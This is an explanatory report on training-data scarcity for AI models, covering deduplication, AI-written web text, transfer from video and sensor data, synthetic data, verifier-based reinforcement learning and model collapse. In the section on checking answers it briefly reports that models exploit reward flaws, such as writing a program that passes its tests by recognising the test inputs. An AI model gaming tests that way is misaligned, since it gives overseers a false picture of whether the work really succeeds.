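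A text can also be unique because it is bad. When Penedo and colleagues built the web dataset FineWeb in 2024, they removed everything in a 2013 snapshot of Common Crawl that also appeared in later snapshots. About a tenth was left, and models trained on it did worse than models trained on the nine-tenths that had been removed. Good pages tend to stay online for years, while many pages that appear only once are advertisements or strings of keywords.

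Repeating a few documents many times can harm a model. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Even careful removal of duplicates leaves some repetition behind. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that well-known cleaned datasets still contain near-copies, reworded templates and pages with the same content in different words.

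In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this last kind of repetition. They used a small model to turn 192 million documents from a cleaned educational dataset into lists of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then looked for each document's closest match in samples of different sizes. Matches get closer as a sample grows, and up to about a million documents they did so at a steady rate. In samples of more than 10 million, they got closer much faster than that trend. Part of this could be because the small model can't tell so many documents apart.

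Stronger models also notice more of the repetition. Kazdan and colleagues compared the adjustments that a document and its translation would make to a model's parameters. In weak models, the two adjustments had little in common. In strong models they pointed in similar directions, so the translation taught the model much of what it had already learned from the original. Kazdan and colleagues express this as an effective number of documents:

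n_eff = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of different meanings among them, and ρ measures how similarly the model treats two documents with the same meaning, from 0 to 1. However many documents a developer adds, n_eff can't exceed K/ρ. If a collection had a billion meanings, the limit on n_eff would be 10 billion for a model with a ρ of 0.1 and 2 billion for one with a ρ of 0.5.

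In tests on models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed that a shortage of unique documents hurts larger models more. They had to use exact repeats, because models this small don't recognise similar meanings well enough, so the result is a worst case. If the effect is as strong in frontier models, the web's 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text would improve them less than the scaling laws suggest.

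### Can developers get more novelty from what exists?

Larger models learn more from the same data. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of text and found that loss kept falling as the models grew, once they penalised large parameter values much more strongly than is usual. But the gains shrank, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 even for an infinitely large model, because adding parameters couldn't supply information missing from the text.

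A model also doesn't need to see every combination if it can work out the rules behind them, just as a child who has learned to add doesn't need an example of every sum. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated in several layers by fixed rules. A model makes little progress on this data until it has enough examples to infer the rules, and then improves quickly. Counting distinct facts understates what a model can learn from data of this kind, but it is still a fair guide for facts that follow no rule, such as a village's population.

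The assumption that data is a random sample does not hold when collectors target what is missing. In the example with an exponent of 0.5, the fact ranked 10,000th in frequency comes up once in about 164 million random statements, but a collector who knows it is missing can ask somebody. Robot developers already benefit from this approach when they record in new places instead of returning to old ones. The main difficulty is knowing what to look for, because people find a model's gaps only in the subjects they think to test.

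Filtering can also raise the share of new information in a dataset. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) removed 20% of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without reducing the accuracy of the models they trained. They also showed that choosing examples well enough could, in theory, make errors fall much faster than a power law as the dataset grows. It was better to keep the hard examples when they had plenty of data and the easy ones when they had little. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues removed half of a large set of captioned web images, dropping images whose meanings were similar to others in the set, with little loss in performance.

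A filter that keeps whatever a model finds hardest to predict would collect mostly noise. Muennighoff and colleagues got better results by keeping the quarter of their web text that was easiest to predict for a model trained on Wikipedia. A better guide is how quickly a model improves on each kind of text. Finzi and colleagues examined a selection method from 2025 that favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. Models trained on the data it selected did better on a set of seven tasks than models trained on a random sample, and that data had higher epiplexity.

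Filtering a collection, for example by keeping only the most informative 10%, helps a developer save compute, but it leaves less data and adds no information.

### How much of the new web do people still write?

The best estimate of AI-written text on the web comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for errors in AI detection. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

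Other figures are higher but less reliable or measure something else. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) cites a finding by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that 74.2% of new pages contain some AI text. This could be compatible with 24%, because the whole web includes pages from before 2022 and so should have a lower share than new pages. The paper also cites an estimate of 30% to 40% for the active web in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Visokay and colleagues' results. According to the marketing company Graphite, the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply at first but was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026.

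At the 24% figure, the web could grow without any increase in pages free of AI text. Suppose the web had 100 pages in August 2025, 16 of them with AI text. If it grew by 10% in a year, the fastest rate that Villalobos and colleagues consider, it would have 110 pages in August 2026. About 26 of these would contain AI text, leaving 84 without it, the same as a year earlier. At 5% growth, that number would fall to about 80. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes web data as growing roughly linearly, so the percentage growth of the whole web may also be slowing.

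Pages with AI text can still contain new information. A plumber who asks a chatbot to write a web page still supplies the prices and opening hours, and a scientist may use one only to correct the grammar. The chatbot mostly adds text that a similar model could already predict. Kazdan and colleagues found signs of this lack of variety in a dataset of 44 million AI-written documents, where close matches in meaning began to accumulate at about a tenth of the size at which they did in ordinary web text. Developers who deliberately train on model output can avoid some of this through careful design, but the web isn't designed as a training set.

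People who use AI may also produce more uniform ideas. Satharasi and Iyengar cite a review of 28 studies, with 8,214 participants, which found that AI help slightly improved people's performance on creative tasks but greatly reduced the variety of their ideas. Satharasi and Iyengar also found that English Wikipedia articles had been growing more alike since 2013, well before chatbots became popular, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

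Slower growth in human writing affects what models can learn about recent events more than it affects when text runs short. New human text is easier to find on well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the web's most central sites and 27.5% of pages on the least connected ones.

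## Does training on video and sensor data improve abilities beyond video and sensors?

Video data, however plentiful, can't keep general models scaling if it only teaches them to predict more video. Most of what people want from these models, such as writing software or answering questions, depends on text. Video can relieve a shortage of text only if training on it reduces the amount of text a model needs to perform equally well on those tasks. Researchers call this effect transfer.

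The value of images and video as a substitute for text depends on the exchange rate, meaning the number of text tokens that each visual token replaces. The indexed web has about 510 trillion tokens of text, and Epoch AI's central estimates for online images and video total 440 trillion. By the delay formula, the visual data would postpone a shortage by about eight and a half months at an exchange rate of 1. The delay would be five weeks at a rate of 0.1 and zero at a rate of zero. The rate can also be negative, if learning from pictures interferes with learning from text.

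### Measuring transfer

The usual measure comes from Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, who trained some models only on Python code and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. They calculated how much extra Python the first group would have needed to match the second, and called this the effective data transferred:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of Python in characters and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python therefore gains the equivalent of about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times what it had. Hernandez and colleagues read a gain of about 1,000 times directly off their curves for the same case, so the formula is accurate to within about a factor of two.

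The benefit shrinks quickly as the amount of target data grows. With 100 times as much Python, the same model's pre-training on text is equivalent to only 11 times the Python it has. Larger models gain more from transfer, but if the model and the Python both grow 100-fold, the multiplier still falls to about an eighth of its original value.

The formula holds only when the target data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues found that when Python data was abundant, small models pre-trained on text did worse than those trained from scratch on Python. That is a bad sign for video, because frontier developers want to improve on what models learn from text, and they already have trillions of tokens of it.

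There may also be a limit to how much video and sensor data can improve other abilities. No amount of street footage, for example, would teach a model the case law on negligence. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines the "transfer gap" in terms of the most that pre-training could contribute even with infinite pre-training data.

### Competition and help between modalities

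Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech, images and molecules. When they trained one model on equal amounts of two kinds, they predicted its loss by taking the average loss of two separate models and adding:

−C + A/N^α + B/D^β

C is the maximum benefit of training on the two kinds of data together. The other two terms are the penalty for sharing one model, which shrinks as the model and dataset grow. Joint training does worse than separate training until that penalty drops below C. For speech and text, the formula predicted this would happen at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and joint training did do better.

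This result provides little evidence about text, although it is often read as showing that modalities help each other at scale. The loss is an average over speech and text, so performance on text could have stayed the same while performance on speech improved. The model was also very short of data, with fewer than two training tokens per parameter, so it had an unusual amount to gain from any extra source.

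Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models, most of them from scratch on mixtures of captioned images, illustrated web pages and plain text. Loss fell with compute at almost exactly the rate reported for GPT-3 (an exponent of −0.049 against −0.048). This shows that mixed models scale well, but the study had no matching text-only models, so it can't show whether training on the mixture raised or lowered text ability.

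One comparison by Shukor and colleagues suggests that models learn language mainly from text. They trained some models from scratch and started others from a language model already trained on 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and illustrated pages. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that in several of these studies, adding plain text to captioned images both lowered the share of paired data and increased the total amount of data, so nobody can tell which change caused the result.

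### What happened to text in the 2026 experiments?

Five studies from 2026 measured performance on text separately. The most relevant, *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), used video without captions. It compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with one trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The model trained with video was slightly better at predicting ordinary web text and slightly worse at predicting an unfamiliar collection of notes. Doubling the training data with video therefore barely changed performance on text. Captioned images harmed it more than video did, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the style of the captions.

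The same study found that training on video transferred strongly to visual tasks. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of unlabelled video answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. Scores rose on mazes and maps described entirely in words, and the advantage grew with model size.

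To match the loss of a text-only model, a model with the largest share of images needed 16.9% more compute in total. Adding the images increases compute by 30%, but this was partly offset because the mixed model needed about 10% less compute on the text itself than the text-only model.

The added data contained words as well as pictures, so either could have produced that small saving. In October the same group, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), separated the two in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models on identical text in identical order, but for one model in each pair they replaced every piece of every image with the same blank token. The difference in loss on plain text averaged 0.006% and never exceeded 0.13%. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a difference of 0.1% at this scale would correspond to roughly 10 billion tokens of text, so the pictures replaced far less than that.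 The saving found in July probably came from the captions and articles around the images.

Spatial reasoning did improve in the October experiment, and the pictures must be responsible. On 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning, the largest model scored 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% when trained with blanks. Much of the steady gain came from tasks such as following a route or planning how to stack blocks. The model trained with blanks rose from 20.8% at 25 billion tokens to 39.9% at 325 billion. If that rise was roughly logarithmic, the model would have needed about 1.8 times as much training to match the one that saw pictures. The advantage was uneven across model sizes, though, and was only about 1.2 points for the two next-largest models.

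*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging figures, based on a scaling law fitted to 268 runs with text, images and audio. In its example, adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the effect of about 51 billion text tokens, an exchange rate of about −0.5. Audio had no reliable effect on text performance.

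The studies may disagree because their models had different tasks and designs. Khandelwal and colleagues trained theirs to generate images token by token with the same parameters that handle text. The models in both studies by Wu and colleagues took in images but were not trained to predict them, and Tong and colleagues gave text and images partly separate parameters. When Khandelwal and colleagues measured image understanding and image generation separately, they found that text helped the first and hurt the second. The −0.5 may therefore be largely a result of training models to generate images, an effect that a developer can reduce by changing the design.

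The limits they found on repeating data are harder to design around. A second pass over the same image data was worth 63% as much as fresh data and a third only 23%, so repetition could at most about double the value of the original data. For text, Villalobos and colleagues allow for an increase of up to five times. If video behaves like images, repetition would expand the effective stock of video much less than that of text.

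Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, tried the cheapest route, which is to continue training a finished language model on video. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 7 million YouTube clips without captions, sampled at one frame every five seconds. They then trained this model and a copy that had skipped the video training on the same questions about images. The video model scored 5.1 points higher than the copy on image tests, 2.9 points higher on video tests and 0.9 points higher on text.

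The text gain is too unreliable to count as transfer. Most of it comes from two reasoning tests, and on one of them, scores from runs with the same starting point differed by more than twice the gain. Both versions also scored below the original model on text, mainly because training on images had made them worse at mathematics.

The benefit also stopped early, which matters more for scaling. Nearly all the improvement on images and video came in the first 30% of the training, which used clips covering about 47,000 hours. People upload that much to TikTok in roughly 45 minutes. Hwang and colleagues leave open whether a larger model or more frames per second would extend the improvement.

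| Study | Largest model, in parameters | Added data | Text ability | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 30 billion | Speech | Not measured separately | Average loss on speech and text improved |
| Shukor and colleagues | 8 billion | Captioned images, illustrated pages | No text-only comparison | Scaled like a text model |
| Tong and colleagues, video test | 1.5 billion active | 520 billion tokens of video | Held | Visual questions and navigation improved |
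| Wu and colleagues, July | 3 billion active | 75 billion tokens of images with text | Held | Spatial puzzles in words improved |
| Wu and colleagues, October | 3 billion active | The same, against blanks | Held | Spatial reasoning in words improved |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 12.6 billion | Images and audio | Fell with images, held with audio | Images also hurt audio |
| Hwang and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 64 billion tokens of raw video | Held against the control | Image and video scores rose, then levelled off |

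On this evidence, the exchange rate is close to zero for general text ability, and it may be negative for models that also generate images. It is clearly positive for spatial reasoning and above 1 for some visual tasks. Frontier models could do better, because all these models are small and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that training one model on several kinds of data hurts performance less as the model grows. But frontier models also have far more text, and extra data of another kind helps least when the target data is plentiful.

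### Wearables, weather and satellites

Developers have trained large models directly on sensor readings, but mostly to improve at tasks that use the same sensors. Google's LSM, described in *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024), learned to fill in missing readings using up to 40 million hours of heart rate, movement, skin temperature and other signals from over 165,000 people, about ten days each. Its performance followed scaling laws in data, compute and model size, and the trained model could then learn to recognise exercise and other activities from fewer labelled examples.

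LSM's forty million hours of recordings contain relatively little data. *A Foundation Model for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research* (2024) notes that LSM used 26 values for each minute, or about 62 billion values in total. At one token per value, that is a quarter as many tokens as the text in Harvard's scanned library books.

A later Google model, SensorLM, was trained on about 60 million hours of sensor readings paired with written descriptions, so that people could search or question the data in ordinary language. The descriptions, which software generated from the readings, connect a pattern in the signal to a word such as "running", but they add nothing about running that a language model wouldn't already have learned. The paper on movement data also mentions work that adapted speech models to wearable signals. That work applied what models had learned from speech to sensor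 data, whereas a developer short of text needs training on sensor data to improve other abilities.

Models trained on weather or satellite data can be adapted to other tasks in the same field. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, trained on more than a million hours of atmospheric data, mostly from simulations and reconstructions of past weather. With a little further training, it could also forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Prithvi, a satellite-image model from IBM and NASA, can be trained to map floods, burnt land and crops from relatively few labelled examples.

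These results are useful to meteorologists and farmers, but neither model handles language, so the results can't show whether a general model would reason better after training on the same data. A developer might still add such data to a general model to improve its forecasting. That would be a reason to collect sensor data, but it would not reduce the need for text.

### Does a four-year-old take in as much data as a language model?

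Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the senior authors of the study by Tong and colleagues, makes the best-known case for sensory data. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have around 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun allows each one about a byte per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1e14 bytes

A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or around 1e14 bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun argues that most of what people know about the world comes from the senses, and that a system trained only on text will never reach human-level intelligence.

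The byte count is reasonable but imprecise. In early 2024 LeCun assumed ten bytes per fibre instead of one, which made the child's total ten times larger. A 2006 estimate based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas supports the lower figure of one byte per fibre. It put the output of a human eye at around 10 million bits a second, or about 2.5 million bytes a second for both eyes.

It is much less clear that a byte from the eye is comparable to a byte of text. At Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens a second, a child's 16,000 hours come to only 1.3 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. That is surely too low, because the rate leaves out much of the detail a child sees. But the two ways of counting differ by a factor of about 20,000, so the comparison depends too much on the choice of unit to be strong evidence.

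LeCun points out that the redundancy people complain about in visual data is what makes learning from raw video possible, because a learner can find structure only in a signal that is partly predictable. However, Finzi and colleagues estimated that text has more learnable structure per token than images or video.

A more serious problem is that a child's 16,000 hours isn't much video. NVIDIA's first Cosmos dataset began with 20 million hours, about 1,250 times as much. Dyna's robot model had more than 60 times as much as a child, yet averaged only 53% on its 14 tasks. If the quantity of visual data explained the gap between machines and children, these systems should be well ahead. Children differ in other ways, such as being able to pick things up, choose where to look and see what happens next. They also learn with brains shaped by evolution. LeCun would accept much of this, and argues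 for new kinds of model as well as new data.

Blind children are the best natural test of whether people need sight to learn language. Many say their first words somewhat late, but most go on to learn language normally. In the 1980s the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child who used "look" and "see" sensibly. When asked to look up, she raised her hands to explore the space above her. Blind adults also know a good deal about colour and appearance, which they must have learned largely from what other people say.

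Blind children learn to talk even though they receive almost none of the 1e14 bytes of visual data in LeCun's figures. They hear about as many words as sighted children, perhaps 10 to 50 million by the age of four, which is a tiny fraction of what a language model reads. Visual data therefore can't simply be what lets children learn language from so few words, although LeCun's figures are often used to argue that it is.

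Blind children learn language, so sight is not required for it. But they also learn about space and objects through touch, hearing and moving their bodies, so their case does not show whether language can be learned from text alone, without any physical experience.

### What did people leave out of the text?

The opposing view is that text already condenses what people have seen and done. People who watched an eclipse, timed a falling weight or nursed a patient wrote down the part worth knowing, so a language model can learn the result without processing hours of observation. Tong and colleagues also describe text as "a lossy compression of reality", so the disagreement is about how much information the compression lost.

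Models trained only on text miss less about space than one might expect. In 2023, researchers at MIT found that Llama 2 models, which had trained only on text, represented the latitude and longitude of cities in a form that a simple linear formula could extract. In the October experiment by Wu and colleagues, which gives a more direct comparison, going from the smallest model to the largest raised spatial reasoning scores by 25 percentage points without any pictures, and adding pictures raised them by another 4 points.

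Writers rarely record what every reader already knows, such as that a towel hangs differently when it is wet, or how far to tilt a jug before it pours. Video should be most useful for teaching models facts like these, and models trained to predict video do learn some of them. V-JEPA 2, a model that LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, trained on over a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot footage, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

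Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in navigation. Their model predicts what a robot's camera will show after a given movement, so it can test routes before moving and choose the one that ends closest to the goal. Replacing half of a 100-billion-token navigation dataset with ordinary video improved its routes. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens, navigation data needed to make up only 1% of the total for competitive results, because the model got the rest of what it needed from general training.

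Researchers still disagree about whether models trained on video learn the laws of physics or a large collection of familiar cases. In 2024, a team from ByteDance and several universities trained video models on simulated balls that rolled and collided. The models predicted new combinations of familiar speeds and sizes well, and improved with more varied data. When a ball moved faster or slower than any in training, they often drew it moving at a speed they had seen before. Neither a larger model nor more of the same data fixed this.

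## Can generated data and better use of old data replace new data?

Pictures and video do little to improve a model's general text ability, so a developer short of text can instead generate more training data, usually called synthetic data, or help the model learn more from existing data. Both options use computing power in place of human writing, and how much they can replace depends on what the model still has to learn. A computer can work out anything that follows from rules, but it can't work out arbitrary facts, such as a village's population.

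Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, build this difference into the scaling law by splitting its data term in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about our particular world. D_u is the amount of structure that many kinds of data share, such as copying, counting and nesting. Computation can produce as much D_u as a developer will pay for, but facts for D_c have to come from the world. The three main ways of generating data differ in how new information gets in:

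| Method | Where new information enters | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting existing text | Nowhere, apart from what the rewriting model already knows | Facts that neither the text nor the model contains |
| Generating answers and checking them | The checker's verdicts, and the people who set the problems | Anything nobody can check |
| Trial and error in software or a simulator | The responses to each action | Whatever the builders left out |

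### Rewriting old text

A model can restate a web page as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. Training on these different wordings helps a model learn each fact better than repeating the same sentence does.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document in a 200-million-token set of web text up to 32 times, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites. The model's loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as if it had trained on 1.48 times as much real text, and then levelled off. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens and had the same effect as 96 million new ones, so each rewritten token was worth about a fortieth of a new one. Inserting generated explanations into the documents, to connect each part with the next, raised the multiple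 from 1.48 to 1.80.

Some of that gain may be knowledge from the rewriting model, which had trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the smaller model was given. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tried to keep such knowledge out by rewarding their rewriting models for staying faithful to the source. Their rewrites were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating the text. At two of three model sizes, training on them beat training on the same number of fresh tokens. But Yu and Xiong measured this with multiple-choice tests and rewarded the rewriting models for text that resembled a collection of written tasks, so practice with the format may explain part of the result.

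*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the largest controlled comparison, with more than 1,000 models trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Training only on rewritten text was no better than training on web text. At the larger data sizes, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. But the web text was unfiltered, so rewriting provided some of the benefit of an ordinary quality filter. The advantage also shrank in larger models, so frontier developers would probably benefit less.

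Developers already rewrite text on a large scale. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture of 20 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were generated, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text. On the middle estimate, there are almost half as many generated tokens in this mixture as there are tokens in all the world's printed books. DatologyAI, which generated the tokens for Arcee, sells data curation, and its own *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports training up to 7.7 times faster than on open web data.

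Rewriting text doesn't add facts, as models trained only on generated text show. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a set of such models, trained on text that other models wrote from chosen seed documents. When asked about subjects outside those documents, one of them declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the model still lacks the facts it would need to answer.

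### Why do mathematics and programming escape the limit?

In some fields a computer can check an answer, and there a model can learn from its own attempts. The method is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of examples to imitate. In the common version for reasoning, it works like this:

1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several solutions, for example eight.
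2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It then adjusts the model to make the solutions with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable.

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct ones score +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time.

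For programming, the checker can be a compiler or a set of tests, and for formal mathematics it can be software that verifies each step of a proof. In both fields, a computer can apply the rules that determine the right answer, so the supply of verified solutions grows with computing power. A proof contains nothing that its axioms don't already imply, but a model can still learn a great deal from one it could not have found on its own.

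The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. It learned with rewards of this kind and no human-written solutions, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to over 70%. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives automatic checking as one reason this kind of training became central to reasoning models between 2024 and 2026.

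People still supply the starting material. According to *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), developers usually begin with a small set of problems that experts have solved step by step, then move to a larger set that comes with only the answers. Models can also generate more problems from existing ones. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which the system then tried to prove or disprove.

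Each yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit of information. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a trillion generated tokens produce 100 million verdicts, or at most 12.5 megabytes. By the estimate from epiplexity, a trillion tokens of ordinary text have about 8 gigabytes of learnable structure, over 600 times as much. This fits the view that training on verdicts mostly strengthens abilities the model already has from pre-training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites recent evidence for that view. If it is right, learning from checked answers reduces the need for more text but still depends on the text used in pre-training.

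Checking answers is harder outside mathematics and programming. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) notes that fixed rules don't extend well to complex tasks and that models learn to exploit flaws in a reward. For example, a model can write a program that passes its tests by recognising the test inputs. *CAPE* (2025) cites a study in which models largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry and economics were correct when an expert had written a reference answer. The method can therefore be used in those fields, but the new information comes from experts, whom developers have to pay.

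### Learning from software and simulators

A model can also learn by acting and seeing what happens. A coding model edits a program, runs it and reads the error message. A game-playing model makes a move and gets a new position. The supply of such experience is endless, but what a model can learn from it depends on who or what produces the responses.

The rules of Go are short and complete, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player in 2017 by playing only against itself. Physics simulators, however, only approximate the real world. A robot that practises folding towels in a simulator learns how the simulated cloth behaves, and if the engineers got the friction wrong, more practice in the simulator won't correct the error. When a model acts on a real website or runs a real laboratory, the responses contain new facts, but they are newly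 collected data, not a replacement for it.

Cowsik and colleagues took the idea furthest by training without any natural data. One small model wrote short computer programs, and a second learned to predict their output. The first was rewarded for programs whose output continued what the second had recently been learning. They had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by adding random bytes. Entropy is a poor measure of novelty for the same reason.

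As training continued, the second model got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music, none of which it had been trained on. The improvement followed a power law in compute, with exponents similar to those for training on real data. Drawing programs at random from the same programming language worked much less well. However, the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and Cowsik and colleagues don't present the method as a replacement for natural data. A model trained this way may learn to spot a repeating pattern in a sentence, but it can't learn facts about the world, such as the capital of France.

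### What does generated data cost?

In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that generating the training data for a new model could take about as much compute as the training. Suppose a developer has a model with N parameters and wants to train a successor with ten times the compute. Under compute-optimal training, the successor has √10 times as many parameters, so each training token costs 6 × √10 × N FLOP. Writing a token normally costs 2N, but the old model has to produce text as good as a model trained with ten times its compute would write. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning step by step achieves this at ten times the usual cost:

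(10 × 2N) ÷ (6 × √10 × N) ≈ 1.05

Generating data would therefore roughly double the total compute, which is only a six-month delay when compute is growing fourfold a year. But Epoch AI called the idea very speculative, since nobody had shown it working at scale in frontier pre-training. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps everything the model writes. If a filter keeps one token in ten, generation takes ten times as much compute as training. Using more compute doesn't always produce better text either, because the benefit usually levels off after a 10- to 100-fold increase.

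The compute needed to generate training data varies widely. DeepMind used about 100 times more compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero than to train it. Rewriting existing text takes far less. Kang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using models larger than about 8 billion parameters to rewrite text. A model of that size can generate each token with less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on it.

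### Does generated data ruin models?

The main worry about synthetic data is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on a set of Wikipedia articles. They had the model write a continuation of every passage, then trained the next model on those continuations alone. Over several generations, the models got worse at predicting the original articles, and the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

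When each model is trained on data generated by the previous one, rare facts disappear first. A fact that appears on average once in each dataset has a 37% probability of being left out of the first generated dataset by chance. If it is left out, the next model can't learn it or pass it on. After five generations, the probability that the fact has disappeared is about 73%. Rare facts like these, known as the long tail, probably make up most of what a large model still has to learn.

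Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. This version gets much less attention, although it is closer to what developers do.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each new generation trained only on the previous generation's output, loss rose. When they instead added each generation's output to all the earlier data, loss stayed the same or fell. Models also deteriorated, though more slowly, on datasets that grew at the same rate but contained only generated data, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference.

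For a simple linear model, the reason is clear from the mathematics. If data is replaced, each generation adds an equal amount of error, so after n generations the error is n times the original. If data accumulates, the i-th dataset is only 1/i of the total and adds 1/i² as much error:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times its original value. Real networks don't always behave this way. In a model that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

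*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, arguing that collapse persists in mixtures unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, as *Position* (2025) points out. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if error stops growing. *Strong Model Collapse* counts it as collapse if a mixture stays worse than an equally large set of real data. Both findings can be true, and a developer who has run out of real data can't use the larger real set anyway.

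Larger tests with real text support a moderate view. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse after one round of training on rewritten text. Textbooks that a model had written from a few keywords did produce patterns that the theory predicts, and they worked badly as the only training data. In 2025, Kim and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of the original text and the output of a teacher of the same size could do better than the teacher. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who discard their human text or can't tell it apart from AI text.

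### How much more can a model learn from the same text?

A developer with plenty of compute can also change the training method. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. This got more out of the data than larger models alone could. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the averaged predictions are better than any one model's.

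Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, combined in this way, matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data. The study's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. A single 300-million-parameter model that learned from eight others kept 83% of their advantage. Eight combined models trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics scored slightly higher on average than one model trained on 73 billion.

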